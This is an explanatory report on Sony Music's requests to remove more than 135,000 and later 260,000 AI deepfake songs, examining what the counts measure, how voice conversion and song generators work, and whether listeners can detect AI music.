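# Sony Music's removal requests for more than 135,000 AI deepfake songs

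## What did Sony Music announce in March 2026?

On 18 March 2026, Sony Music Entertainment said it had asked streaming services to remove more than 135,000 songs. Dennis Kooker, who runs its global digital business, announced this to an audience in London. The company said fraudsters had used generative AI (software that learns from existing material and produces new material like it) to impersonate its artists in these songs. News reports called the songs deepfakes, the usual word for synthetic audio or video that makes a real person appear to say, sing or do something they never did. Sony Music is part of the Japanese company Sony Group and is one of the world's three largest record companies, alongside Universal and Warner.

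Sony can only request removals, and the streaming services carry them out, as Schwarzkopp (2026) pointed out in October in *Sony Music will 260.000 KI-Fakes entfernen lassen*. By then, Sony's count had passed 260,000. Many headlines in March had already said that Sony had removed the songs, including the one on the BBC story that broke the news, *Sony removes 135,000 'deepfakes' of its artists' music* (2026). The story's first sentence, however, says only that Sony had requested removal.

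Kooker was speaking at the launch of the Global Music Report, a yearly survey of the record business. The International Federation of the Phonographic Industry (IFPI), which represents more than 8,000 record companies and campaigns for their rights, publishes the report. IFPI's press release for the launch, *Global Music Report 2026* (2026), put the industry's 2025 revenue at $31.7 billion, up 6.4% from 2024. Streaming brings in about 70% of that, so record companies worry about anything that reduces streaming income.

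The occasion has some bearing on how to interpret the number. In 2025, Sony reported an earlier count of more than 75,000 takedown requests in its submission to a British government consultation on AI and copyright. Music Week's *Sony Music reveals it has taken down more than 75,000 generative AI* described that submission. Both then and in March 2026, Sony was making a case to policymakers or appearing alongside people who were. This is no reason to think the counts are false, but Sony chose when to publish them and how much detail to give.

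### The artists and the alleged harm

Press reports agree that Beyoncé, Queen and Harry Styles were targets. The BBC added that Bad Bunny, Miley Cyrus and Mark Ronson "may have been affected", without attributing the claim. Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Music has targeted 135,000+ deepfakes of its artists' music for removal* (2026) described the same three as "likely affected", and The Daily Aus' *Sony calls for platforms to remove 135,000 'deepfake' songs* listed Bad Bunny as a target outright, but neither offered better evidence. It is safest to treat Bad Bunny, Cyrus and Ronson as possible targets.

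Sony's main complaint is that the counterfeits cause "direct commercial harm to legitimate recording artists", a phrase it had already used in the 2025 submission. Streaming services pay everyone out of a shared pot, so plays of a fake can reduce what real artists earn. Kooker added that in the worst cases a deepfake could damage a release campaign or an artist's reputation. A fan might, for example, hear a poor song under Styles's name, take it for his new single and think less of the album. In the quoted remarks, neither Kooker nor Sony identified a campaign that had been damaged this way or estimated the losses.

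Kooker also called the deepfakes "demand-driven", in remarks quoted in Music Week's *Sony Music has requested takedowns of more than 135,000 generative AI deepfakes*. He said Sony sees the worst of them in the weeks around an artist's release. Labels spend heavily during that time so that fans will look for the artist, and an impostor who uploads a song under the same name picks up some of the listening that the label paid to generate. Music Week added the example of Styles, who had just gone to number one in several countries with *Kiss All The Time. Disco, Occasionally.*

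If Kooker is right, services could watch an artist's name most closely in the weeks around a release. For now, the public evidence is one executive's observation, with no counts by artist or by week. The artists named fit this pattern only partly. MusicRadar's *Sony Music says it has removed over 75,000 deepfake tracks from streaming* had listed the same three acts in 2025, a year before Styles's album came out. Queen's singer, Freddie Mercury, died in 1991, and by October 2026 Schwarzkopp was naming Michael Jackson, who died in 2009, among the best-known targets. These examples don't refute Kooker's claim, which was only that the problem is worst around releases, but they suggest that lasting fame attracts fakes even when the artist has no album to promote.

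### Who does what in the music business

A record label finances an artist's recordings and sells them. According to IFPI's *Global Music Report* (2026), the label pays an advance, provides studios and producers, runs the marketing, pitches songs to radio stations and playlists, negotiates licences and accounts for royalties, the payments due when people use the music. Labels spent $8.1 billion in 2024 on marketing and on finding and developing artists, by IFPI's figures. Sony's takedown requests fall under another task on the report's list, "content protection", which means preventing leaks, theft and other unauthorised use.

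Distributors deliver finished recordings to streaming services. Large labels have their own distribution arms, while a musician without a label can pay a company such as DistroKid or TuneCore to send the audio file, title and artist's name to many services at once. This helps independent musicians, since an unknown songwriter can be on Spotify within days. But impostors can use the same route, because the distributor has to rely to some extent on the information the customer enters. The IFPI says fraudsters upload their tracks through distributors.

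Listeners deal with streaming services such as Spotify, Apple Music and Deezer, which keep the catalogue, play it on demand, collect subscription fees or advertising money, and pay the rights holders. The IFPI counted 837 million users of paid subscription accounts in 2025. YouTube and Instagram also host music, but they accept uploads directly from users, so a fake can reach listeners there without a distributor.

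Each of these companies has different information. Sony knows which songs Beyoncé has recorded but may not learn of a fake until it is public. The distributor has the uploader's account and payment details but may not know what Beyoncé has approved. The streaming service can see who is playing the song and how often. Much of the argument in London was about which of them should check for fakes.

### What counts as a deepfake song

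A deepfake song is a recording made with generative AI and passed off as the work of a real artist who did not make or approve it.

A cover is not a deepfake, because another performer sings an existing song and releases it under their own name, so listeners know who is singing. A tribute act is closer to one, since it tries to sound like the original artist and may dress like them too, but it bills itself as a tribute and audiences know that when they buy tickets. If a Queen tribute band uploaded its recordings as lost Queen tapes, that would be impersonation, but not a deepfake, because people did the singing.

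Songs that use AI without deceiving listeners are harder cases. Suppose a fan makes a voice clone of Mercury (an AI model that reproduces the sound of a particular person's voice), has it sing a current hit, and says so in the title. The fan uses Mercury's voice without permission but does not pass the recording off as his. It is unclear from press reports whether Sony's figure includes songs like this, because the reports described the songs in several ways. The Daily Aus wrote of "voice-cloned tracks", which would include the fan's recording. The BBC wrote of songs by fraudsters impersonating artists, which probably would not.

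Other tracks are fully AI-generated, meaning that a generative model produces both the vocals and the music. Many of these don't imitate a specific artist. Someone types a description of a relaxing piano piece or a country ballad, gives the result an invented artist's name and uploads it. Deezer, a French streaming service, reported in January 2026 that it was receiving more than 60,000 fully AI-generated tracks every day, according to the IFPI. Sony's count of 135,000, which took more than a year to build up, equals a little over two days of such uploads at one mid-sized service.

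The categories overlap, which is one reason people confuse them. A fully AI-generated track becomes a deepfake song when the uploader puts Beyoncé's name on it. But a person can also make a deepfake song by writing it and playing every instrument, using AI only for the voice.

The artist's approval also matters to the definition and to Sony's position. Kooker told the London audience that he hoped AI would give fans new ways to engage with the artists they love. But he stressed that this must come from the artist and not from an AI tool impersonating them, according to Music Week's *IFPI Global Music Report* (2026). Sony's business dealings are consistent with this. It had licensed music to the AI company Klay, and it had been suing Suno and Udio, which make AI music generators, for copyright infringement since 2024. On this view, Sony would like to sell AI recordings of its artists if the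 artists consent.

### What the IFPI asked for

Victoria Oakley, the IFPI's chief executive, used the launch to press streaming services and governments to act. Most of her requests concerned streaming fraud, which means faking plays, usually with automated accounts, to collect royalties. Deepfake songs and streaming fraud often go together, but they are separate problems. A fraudster can run bots on generic piano music without using a deepfake, and a deepfake song can earn money without bots if real fans believe it is genuine, as Kooker had described.

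Oakley asked streaming services to use tools that recognise fake or AI-generated music at upload. "I hate to say it, but it's very simple to fix," she told the audience, though that depends on how well such tools work. Kooker said Deezer already had one, but acknowledged that it was surely not perfect.

Oakley also said that labels, distributors and streaming services must all do more to prevent, detect and act on fraud. The IFPI report recommends that distributors verify their customers' identities, much as banks do, and check that a recording is legitimate before releasing it. It also recommends that streaming services confirm that listeners' accounts belong to real people and use their data to catch fake plays, and that companies share information about known offenders so that someone banned from one platform cannot simply move to another. The distributor checks look the most promising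 against impersonation, because they could stop a song before it appears under a star's name. Detecting bots would do little about a fake that real people are playing.

The requests to governments were mostly about copyright. The IFPI wants the law to require AI developers to get permission before using recordings to build their models, to keep records of what they used, and to disclose those records to people with a legitimate interest. The same day, 18 March, the British government published a report that dropped its proposed exception allowing AI companies to train on copyrighted works without permission. The government would not change copyright law until it was confident that the changes served both the economy and the public, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Sound check the future of music*. Oakley welcomed the decision to "pause and think again".

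Rules about training would do little by themselves against the songs in Sony's count, because they govern what goes into a model and the complaint about deepfakes concerns how people use the output. An impostor willing to upload songs under Beyoncé's name is also unlikely to care whether the software had a licence.

The IFPI's remaining request, that governments require labels on AI-generated content, comes closer to the problem. Oakley called identifying and labelling such material the next critical challenge. Kooker argued that common labelling standards would help the services enforce their rules and let fans tell human work from unauthorised AI content. Labels could certainly help with enforcement. It is more doubtful that they would help fans spot unauthorised content, because a label of this kind indicates how someone made a recording but not whether the artist agreed to it. A duet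 that used an AI version of Styles's voice with his approval would carry the same label as a stranger's forgery of him.

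## What does the figure of 135,000 count?

The figure is a running total of the requests Sony had made by March 2026, and the company has given at least four such totals since 2023. Kooker (2023) gave the earliest in *Statement of Dennis Kooker*, addressed to US senators at their forum on AI and copyright on 29 November 2023. By then Sony had sent "close to 10,000 takedowns" to various platforms.

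The total of more than 75,000 comes from Sony's submission to the British consultation, which closed on 25 February 2025. The Financial Times and The Sunday Times obtained the submission, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Music reveals 75,000 AI deepfake takedowns, slams UK's 'rushed' copyright plans*. Schwarzkopp reported on 6 October 2026 that Sony had given the latest total to the Financial Times. Aristegui Noticias' *Sony busca retirar 260 mil canciones que imitan artistas con IA* (2026), published a day earlier, dates that total to the end of September.

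| Date | Occasion | Running total | Increase | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 November 2023 | Statement to US senators | close to 10,000 | | |
| Early 2025 | Submission to the UK consultation | more than 75,000 | about 65,000 | about 140 |
| 18 March 2026 | Launch of the Global Music Report in London | more than 135,000 | about 60,000 | about 155 |
| Early October 2026 | Statement to the Financial Times | more than 260,000 | about 125,000 | about 620 |

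The daily averages are the increases divided by the days between disclosures (about 200 days for the last row). They are less precise than they look, because "more than 135,000" could mean 139,000, and the increase by October might then have been only about 121,000. Aristegui Noticias is therefore not quite right to treat 125,000 as a minimum. The figure of 60,000 is no more precise. The BBC reported it as the number of songs Sony had identified since March 2025, but it is exactly the difference between 135,000 and 75,000, so it is probably a subtraction rather than a separate measurement.

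Sony also has not said when each count ended. If the total that Kooker gave in March ran only to the end of December 2025, the average would be about 195 a day before that date and about 460 a day after it. The acceleration would be smaller, but the rate would still have more than doubled.

### What one request stands for

Sony has not published its counting rule, so 135,000 could be the number of notices it sent or the number of recordings it found. In 2023 Kooker referred to takedowns sent "to a variety of platforms", which sounds like a count of notices, but in March 2026 the BBC wrote of 135,000 tracks that Sony had discovered, which sounds like a count of recordings. The two counts could differ greatly because a distributor delivers one recording to many services at once. If most fakes appeared on five services and Sony counted a separate request to each service, 135,000 requests would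 concern only about 27,000 songs.

The total may count some songs more than once. Sony told the Financial Times in October that it expected platforms to act quickly and to stop the same content from reappearing, and it described the work as an increasingly uphill struggle, according to Schwarzkopp. So some songs evidently come back after a service has removed them.

The total counts requests whether or not services granted them, so it is also unclear how many songs came down. Aristegui Noticias pointed out that neither the number of removals nor the services' response times had come out by October. There is some evidence that services did not grant every request. Kooker complained to the senators that platforms used loopholes in the law as an excuse to delay, or to leave the deepfakes up. That may have improved since. In September 2025 Spotify announced that it would allow vocal impersonation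 only with the impersonated artist's permission, which gives Sony a rule to cite even where the law is unclear.

The total could also understate how many fakes have been removed. Streaming services and distributors take some down on their own, and Sony would have no reason to request the removal of a song that was already gone.

The total also raises the question of how Sony knows that someone used AI. Software can flag many fully AI-generated tracks, but a good human mimic can also fool listeners, and an impostor can put Adele's name on a recording that sounds nothing like her. The BBC described the latest 60,000 as songs "falsely purporting to feature" Sony's artists, which would cover all of these cases. In 2025, Music Week had written of "digital replicas of tracks by its artists", which suggests imitations of existing songs. The distinction may not matter much to Sony, which presumably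 wants all of these songs removed, but it matters to anyone who uses the total to measure how often people misuse AI.

With this many requests, some were almost certainly mistaken. If, for illustration, one in a hundred were wrong, by October Sony would have asked services to take down 2,600 recordings by people who had not used AI to impersonate anyone, such as a singer who happens to sound like Styles. Sony has not published an error rate, or how many requests services rejected or uploaders disputed.

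Sony also has not broken the total down by service. Schwarzkopp mentions Spotify, YouTube and Apple Music as examples of companies that have to carry out the removals, and the split between them would help in judging Sony's description of the uploaders as fraudsters. Anyone can post a video on YouTube, including a fan who labels a voice clone honestly and earns nothing from it, whereas a song on Spotify has normally come through a distributor, from someone who set up an account to collect royalties. Sony's description would therefore need more support if most of the 135,000 were on YouTube than if most were on Spotify.

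### How the total compares with Deezer's and Spotify's figures

Deezer publishes the most regular figures on AI music. It received about 10,000 AI tracks a day in early 2025, according to Music Business Worldwide. Music In Africa's *AI-generated music surges on Deezer as synthetic uploads spike sharply* gives figures for fully AI-generated tracks: 30,000 a day in September 2025, 50,000 in November, around 60,000 in January 2026 and nearly 75,000 on 20 April 2026. According to Aristegui Noticias, the number had reached about 90,000 a day by October, and on the busiest days AI tracks made up more than half of all new music sent to Deezer.

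By April, Sony's 135,000 equalled less than two days of Deezer's intake. Even the October total of 260,000, which built up over several years, equals less than three days at the more recent rate.

Deezer's percentages make it possible to work out how much other music arrives. In January, 60,000 AI tracks made up 39% of daily deliveries, so the total was about 154,000 and the remainder about 94,000. In April, 75,000 tracks made up 44%, for a total of about 170,000 and a remainder of about 95,000. Nearly all the growth between those months therefore came from AI. The remainder is close to the 100,000 new recordings a day that Kooker said services were receiving in 2023, AI tracks included. It seems that AI music has mostly come on top of what people were already uploading and has not replaced it. (Kooker told the London audience that AI accounted for 34% of submissions to Deezer. That was already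 out of date.)

Sony and Deezer count different things, so dividing Sony's 620 requests a day by Deezer's 90,000 tracks, which gives 0.7%, doesn't show what share of AI music impersonates Sony's artists. Deezer uses software to count every fully AI-generated track it receives, whoever it sounds like. Sony counts songs that pass for the work of its own artists, on any number of services, and only once it has found them. Deezer would therefore count a relaxing piano piece under an invented name, though Sony would not. Sony's count can also include a song with human musicians and a cloned voice, which Deezer doesn't set out to measure because it isn't fully AI-generated.

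Spotify's best-known figure is much larger. In September 2025, Spotify said it had removed over 75 million "spammy tracks" in the previous 12 months. That is about 205,000 a day, or 135,000 every 16 hours. The figure counts tracks that Spotify deleted from its own service, so in that respect it is more solid than Sony's count of removal requests.

But the 75 million figure mostly measures spam other than deepfakes. Spotify's examples of spam are mass uploads, duplicates, tricks to rank higher in searches, and artificially short tracks, which let an uploader collect more payments from the same amount of listening. None of these requires AI. Someone could record rain on a roof, upload it 500 times under different titles, and add 500 tracks to the total. Spotify did mention the rapid growth of generative AI tools over the same 12 months, and it believes they make spam easier to produce, but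 it did not say what share of the removed tracks involved AI. A careful forgery of Styles, three minutes long and uploaded once, would match none of the listed tactics, and Spotify handles such tracks under its separate rules on impersonation.

These figures are easy to confuse because 75,000 is both Sony's running total from early 2025 and Deezer's daily intake in April 2026, and 75 million is Spotify's count of spam.

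### Why the requests sped up

Sony attributes the growth to an increase in fakes as AI technology has become cheaper and easier to use. This is surely part of the reason, but the daily rate would also rise if Sony found a larger share of existing fakes, or if the same songs returned more often after removal.

The count must depend heavily on how hard Sony looks for fakes. In 2025 its staff were searching by hand, according to MusicRadar. Ten people searching this way will find more than five, even if impostors upload nothing new. Music Week quoted Kooker as saying in London that Sony was investing in companies that build tools to identify misuse. A move from hand searches to software could by itself produce a jump like the one in 2026.

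The start of the series has a similar problem. In 2023 Kooker was counting deepfakes "that SME [Sony Music Entertainment] artists asked us to take down". If Sony was acting on artists' complaints at that point and only later began looking for fakes itself, that change accounts for some of the rise from 10,000 to 75,000.

A rough comparison with Deezer's figures suggests that Sony's requests don't simply follow the general volume of AI music. Deezer tagged more than 13.4 million AI tracks in 2025, according to Music In Africa, or about 37,000 a day. It had been receiving 10,000 a day early that year, and presumably fewer in 2024, so the average volume more than tripled between the period before Sony's 2025 submission and the year after it. Sony's rate rose only from about 140 requests a day to about 155. Between spring and autumn 2026, Deezer was receiving something like 80,000 tracks a day,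 roughly double its 2025 average, while Sony's rate roughly quadrupled. If Sony's requests tracked the volume of AI music, they should have risen more steeply in the first period than in the second.

Sony's limited searching may have held its count down in 2025, before it got better at finding fakes. This is far from certain, because Deezer is only one service and voice clones of stars could have boomed later than AI music in general. The closing dates of Sony's totals are also unknown. If the March total only ran to December, Sony's rate rose about 2.4 times in 2026, not far from Deezer's doubling, although its slow growth in 2025 would still be odd. The growth in Sony's total is good evidence that Sony is sending many more requests, but weaker evidence that fakes have multiplied at the same speed.

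### How many fakes Sony misses

Sony believes the 135,000 tracks are only part of what impostors have uploaded. Music Business Worldwide reported this as "likely only a fraction", and Music Week had used similar words about the figure of 75,000 a year earlier. Sony's claim would be true even if it had missed only one fake. The press reports don't estimate whether Sony finds nine in ten fakes or one in fifty, and they give no method for estimating it.

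Music Business Worldwide gave some supporting numbers in 2025, but they count AI music of every kind, most of which may imitate nobody in particular. Besides Deezer's 10,000 AI recordings a day, it cited two makers of AI music generators, Mubert and Boomy, with as many as 100 million and 17 million tracks respectively, and an estimate that Udio's users were generating ten recordings a second, or 864,000 a day. Sony's 75,000 is tiny beside these figures, but much of this music never reaches a streaming service. Even if every AI track that Deezer received had come from Udio, those tracks would have been little more than 1% of Udio's output.

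One better way to estimate the total number of fakes is to have two teams search separately and compare their lists. Suppose Sony finds 1,000 fakes of its artists on a service, the service independently finds 500, and 100 songs are on both lists. Sony has then found 100 of the service's 500, or a fifth. If Sony found the same share of all the fakes, the total would be about 5,000. That estimate would probably be too low, because both teams would look first for the same famous names and so overlap more than they would by chance, but other people could check it.

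Upload dates would also help show how complete the figure is. Sony added about 125,000 requests in the 200 days after Kooker spoke in March. If many of those songs were already online when Kooker spoke, the 135,000 was well short of the total. If impostors uploaded nearly all of them afterwards, Sony may have been keeping up reasonably well.

A second estimate from the London launch has even less support. The BBC reported, without naming a person or study as the source, that the music industry "unofficially" believes up to 10% of content across all streaming platforms is fraudulent. Because the estimate is "up to" 10%, a true share of 2% would be consistent with it. The estimate also covers streaming fraud in general, so it cannot be used to work out how many deepfake songs exist.

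The word "content" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to tracks or to plays, and the percentages for each can differ widely. At Deezer in April 2026, fully AI-generated music made up 44% of the tracks arriving but only 1% to 3% of plays, according to Music In Africa. Deezer considers about 85% of those plays fraudulent, which would make fraudulent plays of AI music roughly 1% to 2.5% of all plays there, not counting fraud involving ordinary music. These figures are consistent with a ceiling of 10% of plays, but they are only weak evidence for it.

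Aristegui Noticias reported another industry estimate, that fraud of this kind could cost up to $2.2 billion a year. This may well be the same 10% applied to streaming revenue, in which case it adds no independent support. Streaming brings in about 70% of the industry's $31.7 billion, or $22.2 billion, and a tenth of that is $2.2 billion.

### What Sony wanted when it gave each total

Sony was asking for something on each of these occasions. In 2023, Kooker urged Congress to protect artists' voices and praised a draft of the No FAKES Act, a bill to give people a federal property right in their voice and visual likeness. In 2025, Sony fought the British plan to let AI companies train on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. Music Business Worldwide reported that Sony, in its submission, compared this to requiring homeowners to tag all their possessions to be protected against burglary.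 In London, Kooker called for common labelling standards. In the October statement, Sony demanded that platforms act faster.

That last total also came during a busy few weeks. On 18 September 2026 Sony and Universal filed a second lawsuit against Suno, over 60,202 recordings, and on 23 September Sony joined an AI policy coalition, the Alliance for Responsible Innovation in the Arts & Media, which had no music companies among its members before then. Both are in The News International's *Sony Music joins AI policy group despite legal battles* (2026). (The 60,202 are genuine recordings that the labels accuse Suno of using without permission. They have no connection with the 60,000 fakes.)

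A company in this position has a reason to choose the largest honest number available, for instance by counting five notices about one song as five. It also has little reason to emphasize successful removals. If services were promptly granting 95% of Sony's requests, the case for a new law would look weaker, whereas a large number of requests with no reported outcomes makes the problem look big and unsolved. Sony may also have reported requests simply because it has a record of every notice it sends, while following up each one would take extra work.

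Even so, it seems unlikely that Sony invented the totals. It gave two of them to lawmakers or a government, where a false statement could embarrass it, and the services that receive its requests could notice a gross exaggeration. But each service, such as Spotify or Deezer, sees only the requests that Sony sends to it, so only Sony could add them all up unless the services pooled their records.

Distributors hold some of the missing information. *UMG, Sony Sue DistroKid To Reveal Scale Of Suno, AI Music* (Houghton, 2026) reported that Universal and Sony filed a court motion in October 2026 to make DistroKid reveal how much AI music is reaching streaming services. The labels want the information for their case against Suno, and a count of AI songs would not by itself show how many impersonate anyone. But a distributor's records should show when the same upload went to several services, which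 someone would need to know to convert the number of requests into a number of songs.

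## How does AI imitate a singer's voice?

An impostor can make a deepfake song in two main ways. In singing voice conversion, a person sings the song, and software changes the recording to sound like another singer. A whole-song generator produces the vocals and instruments together from a written description or a sample of existing audio. During training, both kinds of software process large numbers of recordings and adjust their internal settings until their output resembles those recordings.

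"Heart on My Sleeve", the best-known early deepfake song, was made with voice conversion. It appeared in April 2023 under the name Ghostwriter977, with vocals that sounded like Drake and The Weeknd, and became a hit on TikTok before streaming services took it down. By the creator's account, a human wrote and sang the song, and AI supplied only the two artists' voices. The deception therefore depended on someone who could write a plausible Drake song and sing it roughly as he would.

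### Converting one voice into another

A recording of singing contains words, a melody and a timbre, which is the quality that lets a listener tell two singers apart when they sing the same note. Voice conversion keeps the words and melody of one recording and replaces the timbre with another person's.

*YingMusic-SVC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this from start to finish. It first separates the lead vocal from the backing vocals and instruments, because the later stages are designed for a single voice. Separation is rarely perfect. If some of a harmony part remains in the lead vocal, the software may track the wrong notes, and the converted voice can crack or jump an octave.

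The system then extracts the content (which speech sounds the first singer makes, and when) and the pitch. It also takes a summary of the target singer's timbre from a recording of that singer. The hard part is extracting the content without any of the first singer's timbre, a problem that Liu (2024), in *Zero-shot Voice Conversion with Diffusion Transformers*, calls timbre leakage. If too much of that timbre remains, the result sounds like a blend of two people, but filtering out more of it also removes detail that makes the words intelligible. Liu changed the voice in the training recordings before extracting the content. Any leftover timbre then belonged to the wrong person, so the model learned to ignore it.

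Next, a model combines content, pitch and target timbre into a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each frequency is at each moment. The model starts with random noise and refines it in steps. A singer sounds different on high and low notes, so Chen and colleagues let the description of the target's voice vary with pitch instead of using a single fixed one. They also gave extra weight to faint high frequencies, which models otherwise tend to neglect.

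Finally, a program called a vocoder turns the spectrogram into sound, and the system mixes the new vocal back in with the instruments. The vocoder has to fill in information missing from the spectrogram, which can produce a slightly metallic tone and leave traces that detection software looks for. The instruments probably hide some of this from listeners.

The first stage seems to matter a great deal. Chen and colleagues had ten listeners rate 20 converted clips for naturalness on a five-point scale. With a clean studio vocal as input, their finished system scored 4.26 and Liu's scored 3.98. Leaving the backing vocals in lowered the scores to 3.31 and 2.93, a drop of about one point each and around three times the difference between the two systems. The panel was small, but the result suggests that an impostor who records a fresh vocal, as Ghostwriter did, avoids one of the worst sources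 of error.

Voice conversion also doesn't automatically supply the target's style. Phrasing, breathiness and vibrato largely carry over from the original singer, so a flat performance converted into Harry Styles's voice would still sound flat. In the Singing Voice Conversion Challenge 2025, a research competition, teams tried to change how a recording was sung, and listeners judged whether the result was closer to the intended style. The best systems scored about 70%, compared with about 90% for real recordings, according to *An Extensive Analysis of the Singing Voice Conversion Challenge 2025 Evaluation Results* (Violeta, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Breathy singing, slides between notes and vibrato were the hardest, probably because they involve rapid changes over time.

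Newer systems offer finer control, which may soon let people imitate a singer's voice without being good mimics themselves. *Vibrato Expression Control for Singing Voice Conversion with Improving Independent Control* (2026) describes a model that adjusts the speed and width of vibrato separately. *ProSing* (Guan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies a chosen singing technique to selected parts of a recording while keeping the singer's identity.

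### How much audio it takes and how close the copy gets

The open-source tools that made voice conversion popular needed further training on recordings of each target singer, according to Chen and colleagues. Newer "zero-shot" systems learn from many voices in advance and can then imitate a new one from a short clip, without further training. The clip doesn't have to contain singing. *Everyone-Can-Sing* (2025) describes a system that generates singing from a musical score, lyrics and five seconds of a person's speech.

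Zero-shot systems make it easier to imitate many artists in a row because they don't require training a model for each one. They also need less audio, which makes the most difference for a new singer with one single out, or for someone who has never released a song. This matters less for Sony's stars, such as Beyoncé, because hours of their singing were already available.

Researchers measure how close a copy is in two ways. Software can reduce each recording to a list of numbers describing the voice and compute how similar the lists are, with 1 as a perfect match, or people can listen to the recordings and rate the similarity. Chen and colleagues reported a computed similarity of 0.80 for their finished system on clean vocals, and an average listener rating of 3.08 out of 5. The two measures don't always agree. When the input was contaminated with backing vocals, the computed similarity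 for Liu's system rose slightly, from 0.801 to 0.808, while the listeners' rating dropped from 3.09 to 2.78. A score of 0.80 shouldn't be read as "80% of the way to a perfect clone", especially since the paper's main results include no score for two genuine recordings of the same singer.

The research competitions include genuine recordings for comparison. In the 2023 challenge, listeners accepted the best system's output as the target singer 65% of the time, compared with 80% for real recordings of that singer. In 2025, five systems' scores for singer identity did not differ significantly from those of real recordings. However, the 2025 task was to alter a singer's style while keeping that singer's own voice, which is presumably easier than turning one singer into another. The 2025 result is therefore good evidence that a voice can stay recognizable through heavy processing, but weaker evidence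 that AI can impersonate another singer.

The singer identity test was also hard for listeners, who heard three samples of a singer and then judged whether a fourth recording was the same person. Recordings that really were the same person scored only about 70%. None of these studies tested fans, and people who have heard Beyoncé for twenty years would surely do better with her voice than strangers did with an unfamiliar one.

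### Generating a whole song

Digital audio consists of tens of thousands of numbers per second, so a system that generates whole songs has to produce a lot of data. Most systems therefore compress the audio first, generate new material in compressed form and then expand it into sound.

*A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) uses MusicGen, a 2023 model, as an example. Each second of its audio consists of 32,000 numbers. A compressor cuts that second into 50 slices and describes each slice with four tokens, each an entry from a fixed table of 2,048. The first token gives a rough version of the slice, and the other three correct it. A second of music becomes 200 tokens, and a 30-second clip becomes 6,000. The model learns to predict which tokens come next, much as a chatbot predicts the next word, and a decoder turns its predictions into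 sound.

Other generators use latent codes, which are lists of continuous numbers rather than entries from a table. These models usually start with random noise and refine the whole passage at once over a series of steps. Some recent systems can produce a full song this way in seconds. Jukebox, which generated songs with singing in 2020, took hours, and its output sounded poor. Several newer systems combine the two methods by using one model to outline the song and another to fill in the sound. Suno and Udio, the best-known commercial generators, have not disclosed how theirs work.

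The main difference from "Heart on My Sleeve" is that a generator requires less human skill. Ghostwriter needed a song and a vocal performance before AI could help. A generator can supply the melody, singing and arrangement, and a user who dislikes the result can ask for another.

Some generators also accept a sample of a voice, which brings the two methods together. Zhang, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Unified Song Generation and Singing Voice Conversion with Accompaniment Co-Generation*, trained one model, UniSinger, to do both jobs. On their measure of voice similarity, songs that UniSinger generated from scratch in a reference voice scored 69%, and existing vocals that it converted scored 71%. When they left voice conversion out of the training, the score for generated songs fell to 53%. Four other generators scored between 52% and 65%. (These percentages come from different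 software than Chen and colleagues used, so they aren't comparable with the 0.80 above.)

On this evidence, generating a song in someone's voice is now nearly as accurate as converting a vocal, at least for clips of 15 to 20 seconds. The generated singing still had clear faults. Speech-recognition software got about a fifth of the speech sounds wrong, though some of those errors may come from the software, which would probably mishear real singers too. Thirty listeners rated YuE, an older and larger model, as the closest match to the reference voices, even though UniSinger had the higher computed score.

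### Imitation with and without the artist's name

The obvious way to imitate a singer with an AI music generator is to put the singer's name in the prompt. This can work if the model was trained on recordings whose descriptions included artists' names, so that it associates "Freddie Mercury" with a certain sound. Some commercial services filter prompts to prevent this.

Lyrics can also point a model towards an artist, even without the artist's name. In *Ghost in the Encoder*, Vohra, Kyirong and colleagues (2026) gave the generator ACE-Step 1.5 the lyrics of 2,000 songs by 100 artists, with no other description, after disguising any mention of an artist's own name. They then trained a simple classifier to guess the artist from the model's internal activity as it processed the lyrics. The classifier was right 34% of the time, compared with 1% by chance and 8.5% for a classifier that looked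 only at which words the lyrics contained. The model seems to have learned something about how these artists write, beyond their vocabulary.

Much less of this reached the finished music. A classifier that analysed only the generated audio identified the right artist for 10.9% of songs, compared with 44.9% for the original recordings. The 10.9% is well above chance, but the classifier may have recognised the instruments or mood rather than the voice. The lyrics also came from existing hits, and newly written ones might carry less information. I would not call this accidental cloning, and a sample of the voice would produce a closer copy. But the experiment shows that blocking names cannot remove everything a model has learned about an artist.

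What a model learns depends on its training recordings, which are the subject of Sony's lawsuits against Suno and Udio. In July 2026, Sony filed a second case against Udio, which concerns 30,000 tracks according to Mixmag's *Sony Music sues Udio again*. Sony was then the only major label without a Udio deal, as Moon (2026) noted in *Sony files another lawsuit against AI music generator Udio*. On 23 October, Modrzejewski and colleagues described the claims in the labels' second case against Suno as undecided. Suno was defending the first case by arguing fair use, an exception in American copyright law.

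### Can listeners tell?

Researchers have mostly tested whether people can distinguish AI music from human music, not whether fans can spot a fake of a singer they know. The most quoted result comes from a survey that Deezer (2025) commissioned from the polling company Ipsos. In October 2025, 9,000 adults in eight countries heard three tracks online, two of them AI-generated, and had to say which were fully AI-generated. Deezer reported that 97% "failed".

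This number is less informative than it looks, because Deezer's press release doesn't define failure. If passing meant classifying all three tracks correctly, random guessing would have produced a 12.5% pass rate, but only 3% of participants passed. This suggests that something about the tracks misled people, or that many answered "don't know" and Deezer counted this as failing. All three tracks were rock, and the human one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can't tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025). The study tested many people on very few tracks. Deezer also markets itself as the service that labels AI music, so it benefits from a high failure rate.

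Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Humanity*, ran a more careful test using AI songs that Suno users had posted on Reddit and human songs by independent musicians from a collection that predates Suno. Each participant heard four pairs, each with one AI song and one human song, plus a fifth pair as an attention check. The analysis included 308 people who passed the check and had not heard any of the songs before.

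When the researchers paired songs at random, listeners picked the AI song correctly 53% of the time, which is statistically no better than guessing. When the two songs were similar, they were right 66% of the time, and 75% if the songs had lyrics. Perhaps artificial details are easier to notice when the music is otherwise alike. These rates evidently leave out the 43% of answers in which people said that both songs were AI, that neither was, or that they couldn't tell. If those answers count as wrong, about a third of all answers were right.

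People with more than ten years' experience of playing music did better, as did those who already knew about AI music services. Participants commented on vocals more than anything else, and those who focused on vocal and technical details were more likely to be right. Focusing on these details may not help much against voice conversion, where the breathing and timing come from a real person.

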